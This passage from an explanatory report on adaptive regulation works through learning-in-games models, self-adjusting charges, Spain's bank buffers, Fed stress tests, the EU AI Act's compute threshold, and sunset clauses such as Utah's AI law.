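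Hartline's review for economists, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), restates these results and gives the number of rounds they require. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and three options, a standard algorithm needs about 440 rounds before its bound on average regret falls to 0.1. The review's best bound on swap regret takes about 1,320 rounds to reach the same level. A developer that changes its prices daily would complete 1,320 rounds in less than four years, but an agency that revises a rule every two years would need more than 2,600 years. The agency can still apply the principle by judging a rule on the period when it applied and not letting evidence from calmer years outweigh recent results. Hartline adds that when players have private information, as developers do, low swap regret is not enough to prevent manipulation.

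### How hard is it to steer a learner?

In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that exploiting a learner can be extremely hard in large games, even for a player that knows both sides' payoffs and the learner's exact method. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no fast algorithm can always find a plan that comes within a small fixed loss per round of the best one, even if the player may choose actions at random. The proof concerns the hardest games, so it offers little reassurance to an agency whose choices are as simple as those in the table, since exploiting a learner looks easy in a game with six outcomes.

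A more basic problem for a regulator trying to steer developers is that it does not know what they want. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, construct two games that look the same to the leader and differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any method the leader uses, there is a no-regret learner that keeps it below its Stackelberg payoff in one of the two games, by an amount that does not shrink over time. A no-regret learner can hide which game it is playing by making some bad moves, as long as these become rare relative to the number of rounds.

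Steering becomes possible again when the leader knows something about how the learner adapts. Zhang and colleagues give two examples: a learner with two options that improves its payoff at every step, and a learner that follows a known formula with known step sizes. In both, the leader uses a small share of the rounds to work out the learner's payoffs. It then commits to a rule slightly to the safe side of the one it thinks best, in case its estimates are off. The toll planner in Maheshwari and colleagues' simulation could learn because the drivers also adapted in a regular way.

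### When only the firms know

Firms influence the regulator through direct advice as well as through their behaviour. In *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, Callander and Li (2024) study a case in which only the firms know whether a new technology is any good, and find that more competition makes their advice less useful.

In one model, a regulator decides whether to approve an innovation. The incumbent, which dominates the existing market, and several entrants have each developed a product that uses the innovation. Every firm knows how good all the products are, and the best one would take the whole market. The regulator wants the best product on the market but especially fears a harmful one. Firms can recommend a decision but cannot prove what they say.

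With no entrants, the incumbent will dominate the market whether or not its new product is approved. It therefore recommends approval only if the new product is better than its old one. The regulator also wants to approve the product only in that case, so it can follow the incumbent's advice.

Once there are entrants, the incumbent recommends approval only if its new product is better than the old one and would also beat every rival's. If an entrant would win, the incumbent defends the status quo, however good the entrant's product is. Entrants earn nothing under the status quo, so an entrant that would win recommends approval even if its product is harmful. The regulator therefore learns nothing about quality from an entrant's recommendation.

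The regulator's next decision depends on what it would do without advice. If it would refuse approval, only the incumbent's recommendation can change its decision. Every firm is equally likely to have the best product, so with n firms the regulator approves only 1/n of the innovations that would improve on the status quo. The table uses a 50% chance that any single new product would improve on the status quo.

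| Number of firms | Chance that the best new product improves on the status quo | Chance that the regulator approves it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 38% |
| 5 | 97% | 19% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% |

With enough firms, the regulator would approve without advice, because the best of many products is probably good. It then refuses only when no firm recommends approval, which happens when the incumbent would win with a product worse than its old one. With n firms, it therefore stops only 1/n of the innovations that are worse than the status quo, so with five firms it would let four-fifths of them through. Approval by default is closer to the situation in AI, where developers can mostly release models without asking anyone.

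One remedy that Callander and Li consider is to promise the incumbent a temporary monopoly on the innovation, so that it gains something from approval even if an entrant will later replace it. At a discount rate of about 10 per cent a year, an incumbent that expects to lose the innovation after a five-year monopoly would still recommend it if its yearly profit during those years were at least 2.4 times its current profit. With a ten-year monopoly, 1.5 times would be enough. Rivals in AI are only a few months apart by Amodei's account, and a three-month head start would work only if profits rose almost fortyfold. The regulator could also let the incumbent buy the best entrant, but Callander and Li point out that the incumbent could then pay next to nothing, which would leave entrants little reason to innovate.

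These bleak results depend partly on how Callander and Li expect firms to behave. With three or more firms, the model has another equilibrium in which all of them tell the truth and the regulator ignores any firm that disagrees with the rest. They set it aside because most firms would gain nothing by taking part. That is fair for companies, but academics and nonprofits also advise governments on AI and have less to gain from a particular product. The model also assumes winner-take-all competition, a strong assumption for AI because several developers earn money from similar models at once. Callander and Li expect more firms to be credible in markets with several winners, though each would give the regulator only partial information.

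They name AI as a good fit for the model because competing companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. The model does not apply where a regulator can check a claim for itself, for example through a drug trial. An agency that tests AI models itself therefore depends less on what developers choose to tell it, but it still depends on them for access, as METR did in its study of Anthropic.

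## Do rules that adjust themselves close the gap?

An agency that tests AI models itself learns sooner what they can do, but it still has to turn that knowledge into a new rule. An *adaptive rule* can shorten this step because it sets out in advance how it will change. Lawmakers use four main kinds.

### Four ways to build in change

A *formula* ties a rule to a changing number, as BT's price cap followed inflation. With a *trigger*, a measure that lawmakers have already written takes effect when a stated event happens. A *scheduled review* obliges someone to reconsider a rule by a set date, though the rule stays in force if nobody changes it. A *delegated power to amend* lets an agency change part of a law without going back to the legislature. BT's cap combined a formula with a scheduled review, since Oftel reset X every four or five years.

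| Kind | Effect on the revision interval T | Effect on the drafting delay D |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Falls to the time between new data | Falls to the age of the data |
| Trigger | Depends on when the event happens | Falls to the time needed to detect the event |
| Scheduled review | Has an upper limit, if reviews lead to changes | None |
| Delegated power to amend | Can fall, if the agency uses the power | Falls, because the agency skips the legislature |

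Halving the drafting delay for the AI Act's high-risk rules would reduce the loss from an outdated rule far more than halving the revision interval, so a scheduled review is least promising there.

Writers on AI have shown the most interest in triggers. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes that legislatures pass laws now that take effect only if AI has particular consequences. If AI destroyed jobs, for example, unemployment benefits would rise, and if it created them, companies would lose some subsidies. Skladany also suggests sliding scales, such as limits on training data that tighten as models become more capable.

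Such laws still depend on somebody noticing the event. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), which is about robots that run on general AI models, separates the time it takes to notice a change from the time institutions then take to respond. Robots might take over moving goods in a warehouse while the same people keep their jobs and do other tasks, so employment statistics would not show the change. A rule triggered by unemployment would respond quickly once unemployment rose, but by then it would be too late.

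### A charge that follows the harm

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best theoretical case for a formula. The planner measures each player's *externality*, the difference between what one more unit of the player's activity costs society and what it costs the player, and then moves the player's charge part of the way towards that number. In Maheshwari's earlier simulation of road tolls, the planner instead compared two nearby rules.

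In the notation used earlier for a regulator and a developer, the two update rules are

xₖ₊₁ = (1 − βₖ)xₖ + βₖ f(xₖ, θₖ)

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − αₖ)θₖ + αₖ e(xₖ).

Here f is the action the developer is moving towards, such as its best response to the current charge, and e is the externality. If the action and the charge both stop changing, the charge equals the externality. Each extra unit of activity then costs the developer, including the charge, as much as it costs society, so the developer's best choice is also the best choice for society.

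In the numerical example, let society's cost be the harm, ½x², plus the developer's loss from departing from its preferred risk, ½(x − 2)². One more unit of risk costs society x + (x − 2) and costs the developer x − 2, so the externality is x. The regulator therefore keeps moving the charge towards x, the current level of risk. If the charge starts at 0 and the risk at 2, the charge rises and the risk falls until both reach 1. With c = 1, this is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

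The regulator reaches this result without knowing how strongly the developer responds. If it faces the less capable developer, which removes only half a unit of risk per unit of charge, the same procedure ends with the charge and the risk both at 1.33, the level at which the sum of the harm and that developer's own loss is lowest.

The procedure also adjusts as the technology changes. Suppose the developer's preferred risk rises by 1 a year, the developer responds at once, and the regulator each year closes about 63 per cent of the gap between the charge and the measured externality. The average excess loss is then 0.06, compared with 0.75 for a charge that stays fixed for three years.

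### When the method works

Maheshwari and colleagues prove that the charges and the players' actions converge on society's best outcome under several conditions:

- The step sizes meet the same requirements as in Fiez and colleagues' process, so the planner becomes ever slower relative to the players.
- Under any fixed charge, the players would settle at a single Nash equilibrium from any starting point, and this equilibrium shifts smoothly as the charge changes.
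- Society's cost is bowl-shaped.
- If the players always responded at once, the charges would settle at the right level.
- The actions and charges stay within bounds.

The planner doesn't need to know how the players learn. In *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, an earlier version of the work, Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022) also give a practical reason for the planner to move slowly, since frequent changes in charges can unsettle a system and discourage people from taking part.

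The researchers checked the conditions in particular games. In one, each player's cost depends on its own action and on a weighted sum of its neighbours' actions. The method works from any starting point if neighbours affect each other equally and not too strongly. In another, drivers choose routes and the planner sets a toll on each road. The method is certain to work in this game only if the tolls start close enough to the right ones. The 2022 version adds a game in which competing firms decide how much to produce.

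A small road example shows why measuring the externality can beat trial and error. Drivers choose between two identical roads, and the time each road takes equals the share of drivers on it. If they split evenly, the total travel time is 0.5, and if everyone takes the same road it is 1. Suppose the toll on one road is 2 and on the other 0. Everyone takes the free road, and a planner that tries slightly different tolls finds no difference and stops. The externality is 1 on the crowded road and 0 on the empty one. A planner that follows it raises the toll on the crowded road and lowers the other until drivers begin to switch, and ends with a toll of 0.5 on both. A regulator could get stuck in the same way if its rule were so far from the right level that small changes would not alter what firms do.

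The method leaves out the cost of regulating. Maheshwari and colleagues assume that society's cost depends only on what the players do, and leave the case where it also depends on the charge to future work. In the numerical example with c = 3, the method still ends at a charge of 1. The regulator's loss is then 2, the same as with no charge, while committing to the best charge, 0.5, gives a loss of 1.5.

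### The regulator has to see the harm

A road planner can count cars and knows how much each additional car slows the others. Similarly, Meyers and de Streel (2026) point out in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* that governments can measure carbon emissions fairly precisely, so they can put a price on them and adjust it as they learn. But digital rules have several goals at once, such as privacy, security and competition, and few of these can be measured with a single number.

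If the regulator sees only part of the harm, the formula settles at the wrong value. In the table, the regulator misses a fixed share of the harm, with a = 2 and c = 1.

| Share of the harm the regulator misses | Final charge | Final risk | Regulator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A formula that adjusts a rule loses surprisingly little of its benefit when its measure misses half of the harm. A formula based on a rough measure can therefore be worth having, unless the measure misses almost all of the harm.

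Late measurements increase the excess loss more when the technology is changing. If the preferred risk again rises by 1 a year and harm becomes visible a year after it occurs, the excess loss rises from 0.06 to 0.25. If harm takes three years to become visible, the excess loss is 1, which is more than with a charge set on fresh evidence and then fixed for three years. A formula removes the time officials spend drafting, but not the time harm takes to appear.

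### Steering by the direction of harm

Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, ask for less information. Their planner does not need the players' costs, only the slope of society's cost at the players' current actions:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ + αₖ × (slope of society's cost at xₖ).

The planner raises the charge if more activity would make society worse off and lowers it if less would. The direction of the change is enough because, in the games studied, raising charges always reduces the charged activities on balance. This holds when each player's cost responds more strongly to its own action than to everyone else's.

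Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the charges reach the best level as long as the players would settle under any fixed charge and the planner adjusts more slowly than they do. The planner must also know a safe range that contains the best charges, and it skips any change that would take the charges outside that range. In simulations with two players, a planner that adjusted at too close to the players' speed misjudged their behavior because it measured their actions before they had finished adjusting. A much slower planner made poor progress in the time available.

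The planner also has to choose a target outcome. In their simulations, society's cost is the distance from a target. In the numerical example, the regulator could choose a target risk of 1 and raise the charge whenever the risk is higher. This gives the right charge when a = 2. But if a rises to 4, the rule raises the charge to 3 to keep the risk at 1, and the regulator's loss is 5. Leaving the charge at 1 would let the risk rise to 3 and also give a loss of 5, while the best charge, 2, gives a loss of 4. So when conditions change, a rule that adjusts the charge to meet a fixed target can do as badly as a fixed charge.

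### Spain's formula for bank buffers

Spain ran a large real test of a formula. Banks normally set money aside when borrowers stop paying, which is when they can least afford it. In 2000 the Bank of Spain, which supervises the country's banks, introduced *dynamic provisioning*, which made them build up reserves in good years and draw on them in bad ones. Each year a bank had to add

α × (growth in its loans) + β × (its loans) − (money set aside for loans that had already gone bad).

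The values of α and β depended on the type of loan, and for medium-risk loans after 2005 they were roughly 1.8 per cent and 0.65 per cent. With those values, a bank whose loans grow from €100 billion to €120 billion, and which sets aside €0.24 billion for bad loans, adds €0.9 billion to its reserve. If its loans later shrink to €115 billion and it has to set aside €2.3 billion, the result is −€1.64 billion, so it can take €1.64 billion out of the reserve.

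Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017), in *Macroprudential Policy, Countercyclical Bank Capital Buffers, and Credit Supply*, studied the rule's effect on lending. The rule affected some banks more than others, and they used Spain's register of loans to compare different banks lending to the same company. During the crisis, a bank with a buffer one percentage point larger lent companies about 9 percentage points more. Employment at those companies was about 6 points higher, and their chance of survival was 1 point higher.

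Comparing loans to the same company rules out the explanation that stronger banks had stronger customers. But it measures one bank against another, so it can't show how much the rule reduced the boom or the bust in Spain as a whole. In good times, companies could borrow from banks that the rule affected less or didn't cover, much as American mortgages later moved to shadow banks.

The buffers were also too small for the property crash that followed. In 2012 Spain asked other euro countries for up to €100 billion to rescue its banks and used about €41 billion. A formula adjusts only within the range its designers anticipated, and Spain had chosen α and β from past losses.

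The Bank of Spain also intervened in the formula. It changed the parameters in 2005, and in late 2008 it cut the minimum reserve from 33 to 10 per cent of the losses it estimated were hidden in banks' loans, so that banks could draw down more of their reserves. The cut helped lending during the financial crisis, but banks also learned that the authorities would loosen the formula under pressure, and such an expectation weakens a commitment.

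### Stress tests that change every year

The US Federal Reserve instead revises its rules every year. It tests large banks against a hypothetical recession and changes the details each time. Since 2020 it has used the result to set part of each bank's capital requirement, the *stress capital buffer*. The buffer equals the fall in the bank's capital ratio during the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets.

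Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the published results of four rounds of the tests. Banks' projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated among those that took part in both years. Losses under the different scenarios of the 2014 test were also closely related. They concluded that the tests had become more predictable and arguably less informative. A bank that can predict its result can prepare for the test instead of for a recession. Glasserman and Tangirala suggested more varied scenarios.

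Average capital losses can change from year to year even when the correlation between banks is high. In 2024 the 31 banks in the test lost 2.8 percentage points of capital on average, and in 2025 the 22 banks lost 1.8. Some of the difference came from testing a different set of banks and using a milder scenario. Banks therefore had reason to complain that their requirements jumped from year to year, while outsiders learned little about which banks had become weaker.

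Several banking associations sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024 because it had set its models and scenarios without public comment. In April 2025 the Fed proposed to average each bank's results over two years and to apply new buffers from January instead of October. Together, these changes would make the evidence behind a buffer about nine months older. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models and ask for comments on them and on each year's scenarios. In February 2026 it decided to leave existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered the comments.

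The Federal Reserve accepted a longer drafting delay and, for a time, less frequent revisions in exchange for stability and openness. Publishing the models also makes it easier for banks to move into assets for which the models predict small losses. An AI regulator that repeated the same safety tests every year would face the same choice, since developers can train for a test they know.

### What eight EU laws can and cannot adjust

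*The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* (Schrepel, 2025) scores eight EU digital laws passed between 2022 and 2024, including the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, on how much adaptation is written into them. Its fourteen criteria cover what regulators must monitor, what can start a revision, which parts regulators can change and who takes part.

| Feature | Laws that have it, out of eight |
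|---|---|
| Some duty to collect data on the law's effects | about 6 |
| Reports that computers can process | 2 |
| Real-time monitoring | 1 |
| Concrete indicators for judging the law | 2 |
| A body other than the Commission that can start a revision | 0 |
| A mechanism for coordinating changes with other digital laws | 0 |

Scheduled reviews are common, usually every three to five years. Six of the laws use phrases such as "where appropriate", which let the Commission decide whether to act on a review. Schrepel compares the result to an immune system that detects germs but cannot make antibodies. The AI Act does better than most because it names indicators and creates a board of national representatives that can suggest amendments, but only the Commission can act on the board's suggestions.

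Schrepel wants lawmakers to put stable principles in the main law and technical numbers in instruments that an agency can change. Regulators would monitor companies continuously, and national authorities could start a review themselves when an indicator passed a set level.

The scores measure the texts of laws, not how regulators use them. They also reward quick change, so a law that guarantees investors stable rules for five years scores lower than one that doesn't. The telecom rules that the EU deliberately lengthened from three years to five would score poorly. The most important finding for AI is that all eight laws depend on one institution choosing to act, because a delegated power shortens neither T nor D unless someone uses it.

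### Who can change a compute threshold?

The AI Act's compute threshold shows what such a choice involves. In general, only Parliament and the Council can change the Act, as they did with the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, dated 8 July (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026). But the Commission alone can change the list of high-risk uses and the number of operations above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (European Commission, 2025).

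The law requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, including better algorithms and more efficient hardware (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission has this power for five years from 1 August 2024 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter XI*), and it renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects (activeMind.legal, *Article 97*).

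The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the threshold, and that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

The Commission may have hesitated because developers' growing budgets are a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The power to amend the threshold lets the Commission act without going back to the legislature, but it still has to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold.

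The Act also lets the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact match those of the models above the threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. California's law has no such provision, so a developer with efficient algorithms could come under the EU's strictest duties with a model that SB 53 would not cover.

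The Act also schedules reviews. According to the European Commission's *Article 112* page, the Commission must check the lists of high-risk uses and banned practices every year, and evaluate other parts of the law by August 2028 and every four years after that. The yearly checks began before companies had any duties for high-risk systems, so the Commission was reviewing a high-risk list that nobody had applied. In a 2026 review published by the Council of the EU, the Commission noted that it was still preparing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

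California relies only on a scheduled review. The Department of Technology can recommend a new threshold in its yearly report but cannot set one. The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training a model that the law will cover it.

Neither the EU nor California wrote a formula to lower its threshold automatically as algorithms improve. A legislature could have done so, but it would have had to guess the rate. The table compares two possible rules after three years, starting from a threshold of 10²⁶ and using the two estimates of algorithmic progress from SB 53's first year.

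| True rate of progress | Compute needed for the same capability | If the threshold stays at 10²⁶ | If it falls sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 4.6 × 10²³ | 216 times too high | About right |
| Doubling every 16 months | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4.8 times too high | 45 times too low |

A threshold that fell threefold a year would be 8 times too high in the fast case and about 6 times too low in the slow one. Its worst error would still be much smaller than that of either rule in the table. A legislature that is unsure of the rate could reasonably set a cautious rate in the law and let an agency correct it.

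### Can firms plan around a moving rule?

Critics object that constantly changing rules leave firms unable to plan. Skladany replies that triggers make law more predictable, because a developer can read in advance what will happen if its models reach a certain level. This is a good answer for triggers and formulas. Under a formula, the regulator makes no new choice that it might be tempted to get wrong, so the rule can follow the technology without the regulator breaking its commitment. A charge that follows measured risk can't fall to zero merely because the developer has complied.

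Delegated powers and reviews do less to close the gap, because firms have to guess what officials will decide. Meyers and de Streel, writing for a research centre whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, add that flexible instruments tend to become more binding. The Commission has indicated that developers who don't follow its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI may face closer scrutiny. Officials can then quickly update a code that works much like a binding rule, without a legislature approving the changes.

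### Who controls the adjustment?

When one agency can change a rule quickly, companies can quietly lobby it for the changes they want. American bank supervisors used delegated powers in July 2004 to let banks keep conduit assets out of their capital calculations. Schrepel's proposal to let national authorities start reviews would make it harder for a company to block a change by persuading the Commission alone. But it would also give companies more places to ask for looser rules, including smaller countries that may depend more on a large investor.

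Once a formula is in force, companies have less to lobby for, so they have more reason to influence its design. Spain's choice of α and β determined for years how much each bank had to set aside. But governments can debate such numbers in public before anyone knows exactly which companies will gain.

### Gaming the trigger

Companies can also influence the signal that a rule adjusts to. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties until the technical standards were ready, with fixed dates as a backstop. Companies help write those standards, so they would have had some control over when their own duties began. The final law dropped this trigger and kept the fixed dates. Meyers and de Streel still worry that the delay sets a precedent, since companies may write future standards slowly in the hope of another postponement.

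A formula creates its own incentives. In the numerical example, a developer that plans ahead knows that its charge will follow its risk, so it expects to pay x² a year for a risk of x. It minimises ½(x − 2)² + x² and chooses a risk of 0.67. A short-sighted developer would settle at 1, so foresight makes the developer more careful, which is the opposite of the ratchet effect. But it also has more to gain from hiding harm. If it can conceal half the harm, its yearly loss falls from 1.33 to 1, and its risk rises to 1.

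Lawmakers can make gaming harder by combining several indicators, adding a fixed date by which a measure applies whatever the indicators show, and relying on evidence that the company doesn't produce, such as an agency's own tests or reports from users. Keeping part of a test secret also helps, as when a regulator publishes its audit rate but not the dates. Each approach has drawbacks. For example, several indicators are harder to predict than one, and the American banks sued over secret models.

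## Do sunset clauses close the gap?

A *sunset clause* makes a rule lapse on a set date unless the legislature, or sometimes an agency, renews it. Companies can't move that date, though they can hide the harm that a formula measures or delay the standard that triggers a rule. Like a scheduled review, a sunset clause sets a deadline for the next decision, but if nobody decides by then, the rule lapses instead of staying in force.

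### When no rule beats an old rule

In the numerical example, keeping an old charge θ gives the regulator a loss of ½(a − θ)² + ½cθ², and letting it lapse gives a loss of ½a². The lapse is better when

θ > 2a/(1 + c).

The best charge is a/(1 + c), so a lapse beats the old rule only if the old charge is more than twice the current best charge. If the charge was right when the regulator set it, a lapse is better only if a has since fallen by more than half. The table shows a charge of 1, set when a was 2, with c = 1. Risk cannot fall below zero, so in the first row the developer takes no risk while the charge lasts.

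| Preferred risk a now | Loss if the charge stays at 1 | Loss if the charge lapses | Loss under the best charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 8.00 | 4.00 |

Once a is above 1, letting the rule lapse causes a larger loss than keeping the old charge, and the difference grows by 1 for every unit that a rises. A rule that has fallen behind the technology is too weak, but it still restrains the developer.

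In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier argues for sunset clauses using the rule that American truck drivers must set out warning triangles when they stop at the roadside. A driverless truck has nobody to do this, so its owner may have to pay someone to ride along. This example belongs in the first row, but rules against dangerous AI capabilities mostly belong in the lower rows.

A legislature might still want a sunset clause there, because the prospect of a lapse could push it to update the rule. Suppose that without the clause it would leave the charge at 1 for ever, and that with the clause it either resets the charge to the best value on the expiry date or lets the charge lapse. The clause then reduces the expected loss only if the chance of a reset is above 4(a − 1)/a², which is 89 per cent when a has risen to 3 and 64 per cent when it has risen to 5.

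Those chances are hard to reach. If the House, the Senate and the president each had an independent 80 per cent chance of approving a renewal, all three would approve it only 51 per cent of the time. In practice their decisions are linked, which makes agreement more likely. But a legislature can renew a rule without improving it, in which case the clause has only added the risk that the rule would lapse.

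### What an expiry date does to lawmaking

The law professor Jacob Gersen thinks legislators should use sunsets more often. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), he points out that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in whether they expire by default, which matters because passing any law takes so much effort. The US Constitution has long limited army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because legislators would have to debate the army repeatedly in front of voters.

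Gersen argues that a temporary law need not take more effort than a permanent one, even though legislators must pass it twice to keep it. A temporary law is probably easier to pass the first time, and its supporters put less effort into defending it, because opponents would rather wait for the expiry date than fight for repeal. Suppose a permanent law takes 10 units of effort, and a temporary one takes 7 at first and 7 more at renewal, after which it becomes permanent. If legislators discount the future at about 10 per cent a year, the total is 12.1 units for a three-year law and only 9.4 for a ten-year law. Gersen likewise concludes that laws with short terms probably take more effort than permanent ones, while those with long terms may not.

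The main benefit Gersen sees is that legislators know more at renewal than they did when they first passed the law. This is valuable when the first decision was probably wrong. When it was right, renewal mostly gives opponents a chance to end a good law. Gersen recommends temporary laws for newly recognised risks because people tend to overestimate a danger that has just made the news. With an expiry date, the law continues after the alarm fades only if legislators still think it is justified. He accepts that the public may instead have underestimated the risk beforehand.

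Renewal also brings lobbyists back to the same legislature, so legislators can punish those who misled them. That would help with the problem in Callander and Li's model, where a regulator cannot trust firms' recommendations. But a developer that expects legislators to study its record at renewal has a reason to hide what it can do, as under the ratchet effect.

Sunsets disappointed many of the American states that adopted them for whole agencies in the late 1970s. Gersen reports that the reviews took a lot of work for uncertain benefits, and cites the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's view that only trivial regulations disappeared. More recent findings are more favourable. In *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, Quandt summarises a 2025 study with T. Jones in which agency sunsets were associated with fairly consistent gains, though these varied between states. Sunsets on individual rules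 helped only where legislators examined the rules seriously and a rule would lapse without a vote. States chose whether to adopt sunsets, so other policies may explain some of the gains.

### The argument over financial laws

Roberta Romano, who like Awrey and Judge discusses sunset clauses, would make them mandatory for financial laws passed in a crisis. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she argues that haste does lasting damage because legislators who know little about what went wrong use ready-made solutions that often fit the problem badly. In her view, the law is bound to have flaws because financial markets keep changing, and the American system of checks and balances makes those flaws hard to correct.

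Under Romano's proposal, according to The Regulatory Review, laws would expire after five or six years, together with the regulations issued under them. Congress would write the criteria for judging them into the original law. Romano argues that this "loosens the institutional stickiness of the status quo." *Regulating After Crises* (Blackman, 2011) notes that the scholars Henry Butler and Larry Ribstein had suggested the same for laws like the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal.

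The legal scholar John Coffee objected that Congress can overcome the financial industry's opposition only after a crisis. A sunset would reopen the law years later, when the banks still care but the public has lost interest. Kysar (2011) also finds that sunsets tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

A third objection is that a law's renewal may not reflect how well it works. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models renewal and finds that it depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would apply after a lapse. A law that works well can therefore expire because enough of them are content without it, and a mediocre one can survive because they all fear the alternative.

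Romano's proposal fits her diagnosis, since a crisis law that is far too strict should lapse. It helps less with rules that are too loose. If the American agencies' lenient conduit rule of July 2004 had carried a five-year sunset, it would have expired two years after the market collapsed. Five years would also be far too long for a compute threshold. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of almost 7,800 in that time.

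### Utah's AI law

Utah put an expiry date on part of its first AI law, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). The law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a "learning laboratory", in which companies could test AI products with temporary relief from some rules, such as reduced fines. The chapter on the office and the laboratory took effect on 1 May 2024 and was due to lapse on 1 May 2025. The law also required people in licensed occupations to tell customers when they were dealing with generative AI, and this duty had no expiry date.

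A year was too short to learn much. Each agreement to relax the rules could last up to twelve months, so hardly any full-length trials could finish before the chapter expired. The office also had to give legislators only one annual report in that time.

Legislators proposed an extension on 24 February 2025, and it became law on 25 March, five weeks before the chapter was due to expire, according to AGORA's *Utah S.B. 332 (Artificial Intelligence Revisions)* (2025). The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) moved the expiry date to 1 July 2027 and changed nothing else about the programme. The bill would ordinarily have taken effect on 7 May, six days after the chapter would have expired, so its drafters let it take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house approved.

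In the same session, legislators rewrote the part that had no expiry date. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) limited the duty of licensed occupations to high-risk interactions, such as medical or financial advice, and protected businesses whose AI identifies itself throughout a conversation. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) changed the laboratory more than a year before it was due to lapse. Under the amended *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act*, a company can extend its trial twice instead of once, and the office must audit it regularly. The laboratory is still due to expire in July 2027.

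A new deadline replaced the old one, and the real revisions came at other times. Colorado also revised its AI Act without such a deadline. LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) reports that the state repealed and replaced the act on 14 May 2026, before companies had to comply with the new version in January 2027.

### Telephone safeguards that expired

The American Telecommunications Act of 1996 contained a sunset and a duty to review. After the courts broke up AT&T, its former local companies could not sell long-distance calls to their own customers. The Act let them do so, state by state, once they had opened their local networks to competitors. Section 272 made them run the long-distance business through a separate company with its own books, officers and employees, so that they could not quietly favour it. Most of these safeguards expired three years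 after a company won approval to sell long-distance calls in a state, unless the FCC extended them.

The FCC approved the first company, in New York, in December 1999. It let the safeguards lapse there in December 2002, and the last of them lapsed in December 2006. Part of the section had no expiry date, including a duty to serve rivals' requests as quickly as the company's own. In 2007 the FCC adopted a lighter set of conditions to replace the lapsed ones. By then many customers bought long-distance calls in a bundle with local or mobile service, so there was less of a separate market to protect. A lapse does little harm in a case like this, where the problem has shrunk and a basic rule remains.

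The Act also required a *biennial review*. In every even-numbered year from 1998, the FCC had to examine its rules for telecom companies and repeal or change any that competition had made unnecessary. It had a similar duty to review its limits on who may own broadcasting stations. Formally, a rule stayed in force if the FCC did nothing. But in 2002 a federal appeals court read the duty on ownership limits as a presumption in favour of repealing or changing them, which made the review more like a sunset clause.

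Two years proved too short for the ownership limits. In 2004 Congress changed their review to every four years, and lawsuits over the FCC's decisions continued until the Supreme Court ruled in 2021. In the drift formulas, the cost of each revision was too high to justify a short interval. Other agencies' reviews have had mixed results. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few, while a later study of 22 agencies found that the agencies altered the text 90 per cent of the time.

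### Terrorism insurance, renewed four times

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and construction projects stalled because lenders required the cover. In the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, Congress committed the federal government to sharing insurers' losses from a certified attack once the losses passed a threshold and insurers had paid a set part. Congress meant the programme to be temporary.

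| Congress acted in | Programme runs to the end of | Length of term |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2005 | 3 years |
| 2005 | 2007 | 2 years |
| 2007 | 2014 | 7 years |
| 2015 | 2020 | 6 years |
| 2019 | 2027 | 7 years |
| 2026 (bills) | 2034 | 7 years |

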